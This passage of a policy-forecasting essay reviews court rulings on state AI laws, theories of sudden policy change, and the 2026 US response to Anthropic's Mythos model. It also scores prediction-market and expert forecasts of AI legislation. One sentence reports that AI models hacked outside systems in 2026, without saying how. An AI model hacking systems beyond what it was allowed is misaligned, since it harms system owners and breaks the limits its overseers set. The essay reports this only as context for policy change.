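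A forecaster who expected courts to treat AI like video games would have predicted that states would lose. The table shows early outcomes in five disputes, four over state AI laws and one over a claim for damages.

| Dispute | What the judge did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes | Suspended most of it in October 2024, struck it down in August 2025 | Free speech |
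| California's rule that platforms block or label election deepfakes | Struck it down in August 2025 | A 1996 federal law that shields platforms |
| Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes | Refused to suspend it in January 2025 | One challenger faced no real threat and another had waited too long |
| A mother's claim that a Character.AI chatbot contributed to her son's suicide | Let most of the claim proceed in May 2025 | Not ready to hold that the chatbot's output was speech |
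| California's rule that developers describe their training data | Refused to suspend it in March 2026 | xAI, the challenger, had not shown it was likely to win |

A forecast based on the video-game precedent would have been right about the winner in both of the first two disputes but right about the court's reasoning in only one. Those two disputes were part of the same litigation before the same judge, so they count for little more than a single case. In the Character.AI case, the judge ruled at an early stage and the company later settled with the family, so no higher court decided whether a chatbot's output is speech.

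The choice of precedent matters most for laws that protect children from chatbots. If judges treat a companion chatbot like a violent video game, they will probably strike the laws down, but if they treat it like a pornographic website, age checks at least are likely to survive. Chatbots also hold conversations with children, which courts did not have to consider in either precedent.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal rules. The most recent precedent on commerce favours the states. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, although nearly all the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The justices disagreed on the reasoning, so the decision supports only a tentative forecast that states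 will often win such cases.

xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act in April 2026, arguing among other things that it compelled speech. The Justice Department joined the case, but its main argument was that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it required companies to prevent unequal outcomes while exempting efforts to increase diversity. Few people forecasting from the video game or social media cases would have predicted that argument. Colorado replaced the Act the following month, before any judge had ruled on it.

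## Can a crisis break the pattern?

The base rates for bills, lags and rulings describe what usually happens. Some political scientists think they are a poor basis for forecasting, because policy hardly moves for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. If so, a forecaster who relies on averages will do well for years and then miss the change that matters most. AI policy seemed to change this way in 2026, when an administration that had spent its first year removing AI rules began asking to see new models before their release.

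### Long calm, then sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), borrowing the term from palaeontology, where it describes species that stay stable for ages and then change quickly. They argued that Congress can debate only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves the rest to small groups of committee members, officials and companies, who mostly agree with one another and make small adjustments. The arrangement lasts until opponents describe the subject in a more damaging way, or take it to another committee, a court or a state. Newcomers then join the argument and draw in others, and the old arrangement can collapse within a few years.

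In the 1950s Americans mostly heard that nuclear power meant cheap energy and progress, but by the mid-1970s they heard a great deal about accidents and waste. Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so the most famous American nuclear crisis came after the change that people often credit to it.

The best numerical evidence comes from budgets. Jones, Baumgartner and James True (1998) calculated yearly changes in federal spending authority, after inflation, for dozens of categories between 1947 and 1995. They found more tiny changes, more enormous ones and fewer moderate ones than in the bell curve that would have resulted if budget makers had adjusted smoothly to a stream of unrelated news. Later studies found the same pattern in other countries' budgets. They also found that it was more extreme where more people had to agree,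 so it was stronger for budgets than for hearings or the introduction of bills.

The table compares a bell curve with a standard fat-tailed curve (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom). Both have the same standard deviation, a measure of how far changes typically fall from the average.

| Size of change | Bell curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| Under half a standard deviation | 38% | 55% |
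| Between one and two standard deviations | 27% | 14% |
| Over five standard deviations | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 300 |

A forecast built on the average year does badly when policy changes rarely but sharply. Suppose a policy's strictness stays the same in 19 years out of 20 and jumps by 40 points in the other. The average change is 2 points a year, but no year has a change of that size. Predicting 2 points every year gives an average squared error of 76, against 80 for always predicting no change, but neither forecast helps anticipate the jump.

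Base rates are still useful when there are fat tails. The forecaster in this example should give a 5% chance of a large jump each year, which is itself a base rate. That rate is hard to estimate because jumps are rare. A 30-year record would contain no jump about 21% of the time, and someone relying on it could easily conclude that jumps don't happen.

The fat tails in the budget data don't by themselves prove that shifts in attention cause the jumps, because mixing many steady programmes with a few erratic ones produces fat tails even if each programme follows its own bell curve. These budgets are also an imperfect guide to regulation, since Congress has to set most of them every year but can leave a regulation alone for decades. Baumgartner and Jones accept that their theory describes whole systems of policy and cannot predict what will happen to a particular issue.

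### When harm brought rules quickly

The most obvious thing that could set off a jump is a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. John Kingdon, who popularised the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), thought such an event mattered most when somebody already had a solution ready and the politics were favourable.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined focusing events more strictly, as sudden, rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and officials at about the same time. He compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After hurricanes, Congress mostly discussed relief. It discussed prevention more after earthquakes, because earthquake scientists and engineers were organised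 and had proposals to promote.

The table gives five cases in which rules followed harm quickly, and what already existed at the time.

| Harm | Rule that followed | Interval | What was already waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine, October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 months | A bill first introduced in 1933 |
| Thalidomide, withdrawn in West Germany in November 1961 after causing birth defects | Drug amendments, October 1962 | 10 months | A Senate bill from 1961 |
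| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months | More than a decade of bills on liability |
| "Flash crash" in US share prices, 6 May 2010 | Trading pauses for single shares, 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks | Pauses for the whole market, in place since 1988 |
| Ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Binding security directive for pipelines, May 2021 | 3 weeks | Voluntary security guidelines |

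Congress took 8 to 17 months to respond, while regulators using existing powers took weeks. In all five cases, someone had written a related text before the harm occurred, so a forecaster can get an idea of what a crisis would produce by reading existing bills and guidelines.

The two drug laws differ in how much the harm changed the bill already before Congress. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. Its maker had dissolved a drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture, and no law required a test. Congress had been discussing a drug bill for almost five years, but it was only after the deaths that the bill required companies to show a new drug was safe before selling it.

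The thalidomide scandal gave a drug bill the votes it needed to pass, but much of the bill's content had already been drafted. The bill came from Senator Estes Kefauver's investigation of drug prices. It was losing ground until July 1962, when the *Washington Post* reported how one reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept thalidomide off the American market. President Kennedy signed the resulting amendments 87 days later. Their best-known provision required companies to prove that a drug worked, although the scandal was about thalidomide's safety rather than its effectiveness as a sedative.

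During the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved rules under which exchanges would pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Its staff and those of another regulator published their joint account of the crash almost four months after that. A harder measure, an audit trail covering every order in the market, took longer. The SEC proposed it in May 2010 but adopted it only in July 2012. A forecast that a crisis will lead to new rules should therefore specify which rules.

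### Large harms that changed little

Equifax, a credit-reporting company, disclosed in September 2017 that hackers had taken the personal data of about 147 million Americans. Congress made credit freezes free the following May, but it passed no general law on data security. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on Facebook users, as many as 87 million by Facebook's later estimate. Mark Zuckerberg testified before Congress within a month, and the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion the next year. By the end of 2025 Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law.

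Congress passed no privacy law after the Cambridge Analytica reports, but California passed one within 103 days. A property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had been collecting signatures to put a privacy measure to voters, and legislators acted quickly so that he would withdraw it. California therefore already had a draft and a deadline when the scandal broke, and Washington did not. A draft alone isn't enough, since Congress had seen plenty of data-security bills before the Equifax breach.

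Even similar harms can have different effects. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate. After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a gun law in about a month.

A forecaster needs to know how often a disaster leads to a law. People who argue that disasters make law usually start with the laws instead, and most famous safety laws did follow a disaster. Suppose that over 50 years an industry has a serious accident in 20 of them, and that Congress passes four major laws, three of them in accident years. Accident years then produced 75% of the laws, but a law passed in only 15% of accident years. The chance of a law was about 3% in years without an accident and 8% over the whole period. An accident therefore raises the chance more than fourfold, but a forecaster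 who learns of one should move from 8% to 15%, not to 75%.

Nobody has a complete list of technological harms from which to calculate how often crises lead to regulation. A list drawn from memory would have the same survivorship bias as lists of regulated technologies, so it would overstate the effect of crises.

### From Mythos to the June order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, in which companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase would work to secure important software. The companies received Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because of its ability to find security flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system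 and web browser.

Four weeks later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described Mythos as the first model to trigger panic. The Trump administration, which had rescinded Biden's AI order on its first day, was now considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. The reversal was sharper because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" only two months earlier.

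President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that he had just spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, formerly his official AI adviser. Fortune (2026) also cited reports of efforts to get Vice President Vance's staff to raise objections.

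He signed a different version on 2 June, eight weeks after the Glasswing announcement. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set 90 days of early government access to new models and that the final order set 30. The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to do the following within 60 days:

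- develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, so that the director of the National Security Agency can decide which ones count as "covered frontier models";
- design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners;
- let developers and the government choose together which partners get early access.

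The order also directed agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate fixes for software flaws. It ruled out using the section on frontier models to create any mandatory licence or approval. The order bound federal agencies, but developers could decline to take part. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked, required developers to report their safety tests, so Trump's order was weaker in this respect.

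Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, described a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) called the change "small but meaningful". Both descriptions can be right, because the White House changed its position a great deal but barely changed companies' legal duties.

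### Capability, lobbying and the election

There is fairly good evidence that Mythos caused the June order. The White House began planning within weeks of the announcement, and Cameron reports that Mythos partly inspired the abandoned draft. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) also names the model as the trigger, though it is a second-hand account that relies on unnamed officials. The order's content fits too, since its test for covered models concerns only hacking, and an order prompted mainly by worries about jobs or chatbots would have been different.

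Mythos was an unusual focusing event, however. In all five historical cases, the harm had already happened, whereas Anthropic announced that its product could do harm and restricted access to it. This fits only the part of Birkland's definition about revealing possible harm. Which company made the announcement probably mattered little, because by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities and another announcement would have raised the same question.

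Mythos's hacking ability does not explain the order's text, because the model was as capable on 21 May, when Trump refused to sign, as on 2 June, when he signed. Between those dates, the order changed in ways its industry critics wanted. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticised the administration's contradictory impulses on regulating AI and its susceptibility to outside interests. Both are hard to model from past cases. The German Marshall Fund also credits the coming midterm elections, and Axios mentions growing hostility to AI among voters, including Republicans. A forecaster who knew only that a dangerous model was coming could reasonably have predicted some federal response, but not its form.

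### More incidents, weaker terms

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, only two days after the 60-day deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it would exempt lower-cost "open" models. The White House did not publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that concern about threats from AI was growing in the meantime.

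By late September there had been real incidents, including several in which AI models hacked outside systems. On 29 September Trump signed two documents that are easily confused, an executive order and an accord with the heads of leading AI companies. The order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their documents, but it regulated nothing, and Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that it left legal definitions unchanged for now.

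Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord that contains the safety commitments. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

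In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. The timing supports this, but the midterm elections were also five weeks away, and Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. If incidents reliably led to stricter rules, September should have brought stricter rules than June did. Instead, Trump promised that same day that the government would not limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails".

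The accord states that it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. That clause could matter because pipeline operators also had voluntary guidelines until an attack led officials to impose binding rules within three weeks. If AI causes a serious disaster, the June framework and the September accord could serve as drafts for binding rules. Both came from the executive branch, though, and Congress would have to act before either could become a statute.

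### The one binding step

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order that ruled out licensing, Anthropic announced that the government had directed it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This directive, the government's most forceful act of the year, was in neither document. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it unprecedented and reported that Anthropic had shut off the models for every customer to ensure it complied. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) noted that the government had not published the directive. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

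A forecaster watching bills and draft orders would have had little chance of predicting this. Like the SEC after the flash crash, the Commerce Department could act without waiting for Congress, and it used export controls, which officials had developed for other purposes.

The episode may also have put pressure on companies to accept the voluntary arrangements. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report, described the administration as deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. OpenAI had already agreed to restrict its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. Companies that had watched Anthropic shut down two products may have found such a request hard to refuse, though nobody has shown that this was why OpenAI complied.

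On 29 June the federal government was restricting access to a frontier model by binding order, but on 1 July, according to the public record, it no longer was.

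## How have forecasts of AI regulation fared so far?

Since 2021, people on forecasting sites have predicted AI laws, and a few have bet their own money. Few of these forecasts have a stated probability, a known date and a settled outcome, so they are only a limited test of forecasters' skill. Crowds were usually accurate in the last weeks before a decision. Forecasts made half a year or more ahead were less accurate, and the worst expected Congress to act far too soon.

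### The AI Act's last months

On 21 December 2021, eight months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Schoenegger asked Metaculus users when the EU would pass it. The final median answer from 55 forecasters was 30 May 2024, nine days after the true date. But by then they had little left to predict, because the European Parliament had approved the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46. *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved* (Meyer, 2024) described the member states' approval as a rubber stamp. A median from December 2021 would be a much better test. The simple rule available then, that EU laws take about 20 months, gave a date 17 months too early.

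The same problem affects *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, a question that RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) posted on Metaculus in October. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.) The final forecast was 99%, and the answer was yes. The outcome had been in doubt in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models, but the political agreement that December included some.

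Two other crowds forecast events only weeks away. In early June 2023, 33 Metaculus users gave a 62% chance that the Parliament would adopt its negotiating position by the middle of the month, and it did. That estimate was too low, given that the text had already passed in committee. Good Judgment Open users gave the Act a 16% chance of appearing in the EU's Official Journal before 25 May 2024, and it appeared in July.

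IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations face tight timeline ahead of EU elections* quoted Kai Zenner, a parliamentary aide who worked on the Act, as giving it a "50-50 chance" of passing before the June 2024 elections. It passed 16 days before them. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so the outcome can't show whether he was right.

### Hammond's bet on Congress

On 11 August 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, announced a public bet in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023). If Congress passed "major AI regulation" and the president signed it by 10 January 2025, Ezra Brodey would pay Hammond $400. Otherwise Hammond would pay Brodey $800. If p is the chance of such a law, Hammond's expected gain in dollars was:

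400p − 800(1 − p)

This is zero when p is two-thirds, so someone betting purely for money would take Hammond's side only if they thought a law was at least 67% likely. Hammond may also have wanted publicity for his argument. He wrote in the same article that the chance of a law might not be high in absolute terms, only higher than most people thought, which is hard to reconcile with the odds he accepted.

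Manifold's *Will the U.S. Congress pass, by January 10, 2025, a major bill* had broad criteria. It listed seven headings, from privacy to training runs, and a single provision under any of them was enough. For instance, a duty to disclose the computing power used in training would have counted. The law did not have to be comprehensive, well designed or already in effect.

Hammond made one of the clearest cases against relying on base rates. He granted that Congress usually does nothing, that it had a backlog of bills to finish, and that elections slow it down. But he argued that "no change" can be the best single guess even when the chance of a sudden, large change is much higher than recent years suggest. His main example was the CARES Act, the $2.2 trillion pandemic relief law that Congress passed about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. A forecaster would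 not have predicted it from the bills pending in January 2020. That was also an election year, yet Congress was unusually productive.

He added that a widespread belief that nothing will pass can be self-fulfilling. AI companies were asking for rules, and the EU's law might pressure Washington. Most importantly, he thought that an AI equivalent of March 2020 could come within 12 to 18 months and prompt Congress to act.

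Hammond lost. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. President Trump signed it four months after the deadline. It could have become law in time, because the Senate passed a version in December 2024 and the first draft of that month's government funding bill included it. Republican leaders dropped the draft after Trump and Elon Musk attacked it. If the draft had passed, Hammond and Brodey might have disagreed over whether a ban on publishing images restricted AI systems.

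One lost bet does not refute the argument about sudden change, but that argument alone could not justify the odds. A 67% chance over the bet's 17 months implies a chance of about 54% per year. If Congress makes a sudden, large change on a given issue once every 20 years, the chance over 17 months is about 7%. Hammond needed good evidence that the trigger was close to justify 67% instead. The nearest thing to the alarm he described, the response to Anthropic's Mythos model, came 32 months after his article and produced an executive order with voluntary terms, not a statute.

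Other forecasters stayed closer to the base rate. Six weeks before the deadline, Manifold traders gave Hammond's event a 14% chance, and by 16 December they gave it 8%. For the following year, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a federal law would substantively regulate AI before 2026. Its forecasters put the chance at 1% in June 2025 and still at 1% when the question closed, and no such law passed.

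### California's veto and what followed

SB 1047, the California bill on frontier AI, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed it in August 2024, which left the decision to Governor Gavin Newsom. The base rate for bills at that stage becoming law was 82%.

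Traders expected Newsom to veto SB 1047. On 20 September, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* listed related markets that gave a 75% chance of a veto, and 26% and 23% chances that the bill would become law. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* resolved no. A forecast of 23% scores 0.05, while the base rate of 82% scores 0.67. The traders had information that the base rate left out, since Newsom had said publicly on 17 September that he worried about the bill's chilling effect on the industry.

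Traders were less sure what Governor Newsom would do after he vetoed SB 1047. At the end of January 2025, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51%, with only ten traders. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called it the weaker sequel to SB 1047 and noted that Newsom had convened a working group on AI policy after the veto. A governor who commissions advice on regulating a subject is more likely than most to accept a milder bill, so in hindsight the traders could have assigned a higher probability.

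### Nine forecasts of seven events

The table gives the settled yes-or-no forecasts. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Question | Forecaster | When given | Chance of yes | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act by mid-June 2023 | Metaculus | June 2023 | 62% | Yes | 0.14 |
| Congress passes major AI regulation by 10 January 2025 | Hammond | August 2023 | 67% or more | No | 0.44 or more |
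| Same question | Manifold | November 2024 | 14% | No | 0.02 |
| AI Act includes rules for foundation models | RyanBeck and colleagues' question | Final forecast, 2024 | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| AI Act published before 25 May 2024 | Good Judgment Open | Final forecast, May 2024 | 16% | No | 0.03 |
| SB 1047 becomes law | Manifold | September 2024 | 23% | No | 0.05 |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold | January 2025 | 51% | Yes | 0.24 |
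| Federal law regulates AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | June 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Similar question | Metaculus | October 2025 | 2% | No | 0.0004 |

The six forecasts made within about three months of the outcome have an average Brier score of 0.04. The three made more than six months ahead average 0.23, little better than a coin toss. Hammond's bet accounts for most of that, and the other two average 0.12. Averaging one crowd forecast for each of the seven events gives 0.07.

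These averages probably overstate the crowds' skill. A simple rule that Congress passes nothing and the EU finishes what it starts on time would have correctly predicted four of the five events outside California. The crowds clearly beat simple rules on two questions, SB 1047 and the AI Act's publication date.

Seven events are also too few to show whether a forecaster is calibrated, and they are not independent, since three concern the AI Act and two concern Congress. Adding one more question, Metaculus' *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?*, would nearly double the crowd's average score, from 0.07 to 0.13. That question closed with the crowd at 25% and resolved yes, for a score of 0.56.

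The set is self-selected in several ways. Users of these sites write most of the questions and choose which to answer, and people rarely bet publicly on outcomes they consider unlikely. The settled questions are mostly short-term because those with distant deadlines are still open. Even the RAND programme, which scored 298 questions on all subjects before it closed, supplies only one row.

### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

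On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. Many forecasts of how the AI provision would fare in the Senate focused on procedure. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a bill that needs only a simple majority may not contain provisions unrelated to the budget. In the comments on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), one trader argued that the real question was whether the Senate would in effect abolish the filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most bills.

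Traders who bet against the moratorium because they expected the Byrd rule to block it were right that it would fail, but not for that reason. Senator Ted Cruz had rewritten it as a condition for federal broadband money, and that version survived the Byrd rule. According to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn then agreed to cut the moratorium to five years, with exceptions meant to protect children online, but Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

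Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst quoted in the same article, said that the contest had been very close despite that margin. In his account, Republican leaders knew they had lost and arranged a nearly unanimous vote to reunite the party before the vote on the whole bill. If he is right, it was not foolish to give the moratorium a 40% chance in late June. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* suggests that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed, because child safety concerned Blackburn far more than extreme risks did. Nobody can test that claim, but it fits the order that Trump signed in December, which exempted state laws on child safety.

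The published probabilities are of little use for judging forecasters. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) opened the day before the vote, so its 0.1% mostly reflects the result. The 3% on Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) is undated and may also have been recorded after the vote.

### An order in two months, but no ruling

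In October 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that within a year Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December. The State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* calls the prediction "partially resolved" but says that the order does not ban anything. The order called for a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the task force began work in January 2026. The order leaves alone state laws on data centre permits and government purchasing.

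The first half was a good forecast. The Senate had just rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, so predicting another attempt by a different route took some insight. The second half was almost certain to fail, because lawsuits rarely reach the Supreme Court within a year. If the order had a 60% chance of being signed, and the justices had a 5% chance of ruling on it in time and a two-in-three chance of then striking it down, the combined chance would be 2%. The year ended without a ruling, so the prediction as worded was wrong.

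The Manifold market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave a probability of 38% on 24 November 2025, when Republicans were trying to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence act. Congress left preemption out of that act, and the probability was 24% in March 2026.

### Britain's missing bill

In Britain, promises of AI regulation have been poor forecasts even though the people making them had the power to keep them. Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the party won a large majority the next month. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans, the new government said it would seek to legislate, but none of the roughly 40 bills it listed was an AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would come the following year. By June 2025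 ministers were planning a broader bill for a later session of Parliament, and in late 2026 there was still no bill.

British governments with large majorities pass nearly all the bills they introduce, but that base rate would have misled a forecaster here because it was uncertain whether ministers would introduce an AI bill at all. Newspapers reported that ministers were waiting partly because they wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

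The same sentence of the manifesto promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and Parliament did so within a year by adding an offence to a data bill. The ban could be added to a bill on another subject because it was narrow and had few opponents, but duties on frontier developers needed a separate bill.

### Did anyone expect federal review of new models?

Before June 2026, forecasters thought it fairly unlikely that the US government would require developers to check their models. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave about a 35% chance of mandatory federal safety checks before 20 January 2029 (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). By October their forecast had fallen to 25%.

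The blog Astral Codex Ten included a similar question in its 2026 forecasting contest on Metaculus, about whether a new federal law or executive order will impose at least one AI safety requirement on a private company during the year. A Manifold market tied to the question gave a probability of 37% on 8 January and 26% on 9 May. On 26 July, the Metaculus forecast was 21%, based on 820 forecasters.

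The forecast probability that something will happen by a deadline should fall towards zero as the deadline approaches, even if there is no news. One reader of the blog complained that many of the previous year's forecasts amounted to a straight line from the base rate to zero. The table compares the forecasts for several open questions with the decline that would come from the passage of time alone if the annual hazard stayed constant.

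| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Expected from time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal AI safety requirement in 2026 | 37%, 8 January | 26%, 9 May | 26% |
| Same question | 37%, 8 January | 21%, 26 July | 18% |
| Federal preemption law by 3 January 2027 | 38%, November 2025 | 24%, March 2026 | 29% |
| AI regulation becomes federal law in 2026 (Kalshi) | 32%, March | 17%, early June | about 24% |
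| Mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029 | 35%, August 2025 | 25%, October 2025 | 34% |

The March price in the Kalshi row comes from Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*. The first row is the most revealing because the price on 9 May was what it would have been if nothing had happened, even though Anthropic had announced Mythos and the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. Traders may have thought any order would be voluntary, or they may have paid little attention, since the market had only 34 of them.

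If it was the former, they were right. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) both reported that Trump's order of 2 June was voluntary for developers. The contest question requires a binding duty, so that order should not count. Ten days later, a Commerce Department directive cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. That directive was binding, but it was neither a statute nor an executive order, so it probably doesn't count either.

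If the year ends without a qualifying rule, the January forecast of 37% will score 0.14, which is respectable. But someone relying on it would have learned nothing about the year's most important federal changes, because the question covered only mandatory rules made in two specific ways.

### Where the errors came from

The most common large error was to expect a national statute too soon. Hammond and Kyle both made it, as did some traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. On 30 November 2024, after Trump's election, Manifold traders put the chance that the United States would regulate AI development by the end of 2025 at 43%. In October 2025 they still put it at 15%, while Metaculus forecasters gave a federal AI law a 2% chance. Forecasters were instead too cautious about two legislatures that pass laws more readily, California's in 2025 and the European Parliament in 2023.

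Errors about dates were less one-sided. In 2021, a forecaster who applied the EU's average time to pass a law would have expected the AI Act too early, while Metaculus users in the last weeks expected it slightly too late. The State of AI Report's prediction was also wrong about timing, because it allowed no time for the lower courts.

Decisions by presidents and agencies are harder to forecast than statutes because one person can reverse them. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, for example, the crowd lowered its estimate of the chance of new or expanded AI export controls in 2025 from 56% to 10% between the end of July and early December, while its forecast for a federal AI statute stayed at 1%. A forecast of an executive decision can therefore go out of date in a few months, so each one needs the date it was made.

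Vague questions caused errors that political insight could not have prevented. In Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025), 100 traders bet on whether the moratorium would survive. When the Senate version began to penalise states instead of banning their laws, the market's creator had to decide how large a penalty would count as a ban. He decided that $500 million or less per state would not count, but that $40 billion might. After the Senate vote, he reopened the question of how to resolve the market.

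The answers to some questions depend on their exact wording. The 2017 resolution behind the personhood question asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for advanced robots but did not grant one. In August 2023 Hammond cited a Metaculus forecast of a 75% chance that laws requiring AI systems that imitate people to disclose that they are AI would be "in place" before 2025. The AI Act, which contains such a requirement, entered into force in August 2024, but the requirement began to apply only in August 2026.

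A vague forecasting question may stay unsettled even after a relevant law passes. In April 2025, traders in Manifold's market *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* put the chance of federal restrictions on pornographic deepfakes by January 2027 at 75%. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act the next month. By October the probability had fallen to 45%, presumably because the market's roughly 20 traders disagreed about whether a law against publishing such images was an AI regulation.

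## What base rates should a forecaster of AI regulation start from?

Samuel Hammond accepted odds that implied a 67% chance of a major federal AI law by early 2025, and Manifold traders later put the chance at 43% by the end of that year. A base rate for federal technology laws would have helped them see how much special evidence they needed to justify those figures. To calculate a base rate, a forecaster has to decide which past cases AI resembles, and the most popular comparisons contradict one another.

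### Four analogies, four forecasts

Vermeer's RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compared generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Influential people were already proposing to govern AI like one or another of these technologies. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vermeer was looking for lessons rather than forecasts, but anyone who thinks AI will follow one of these histories can base a forecast on it.

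| Technology | What happened | Implied forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | A 1946 US law gave the government ownership of all fissionable material. An international agency followed in 1957 and a non-proliferation treaty in 1968. | A strict national law soon after the first shock, and a treaty about two decades later |
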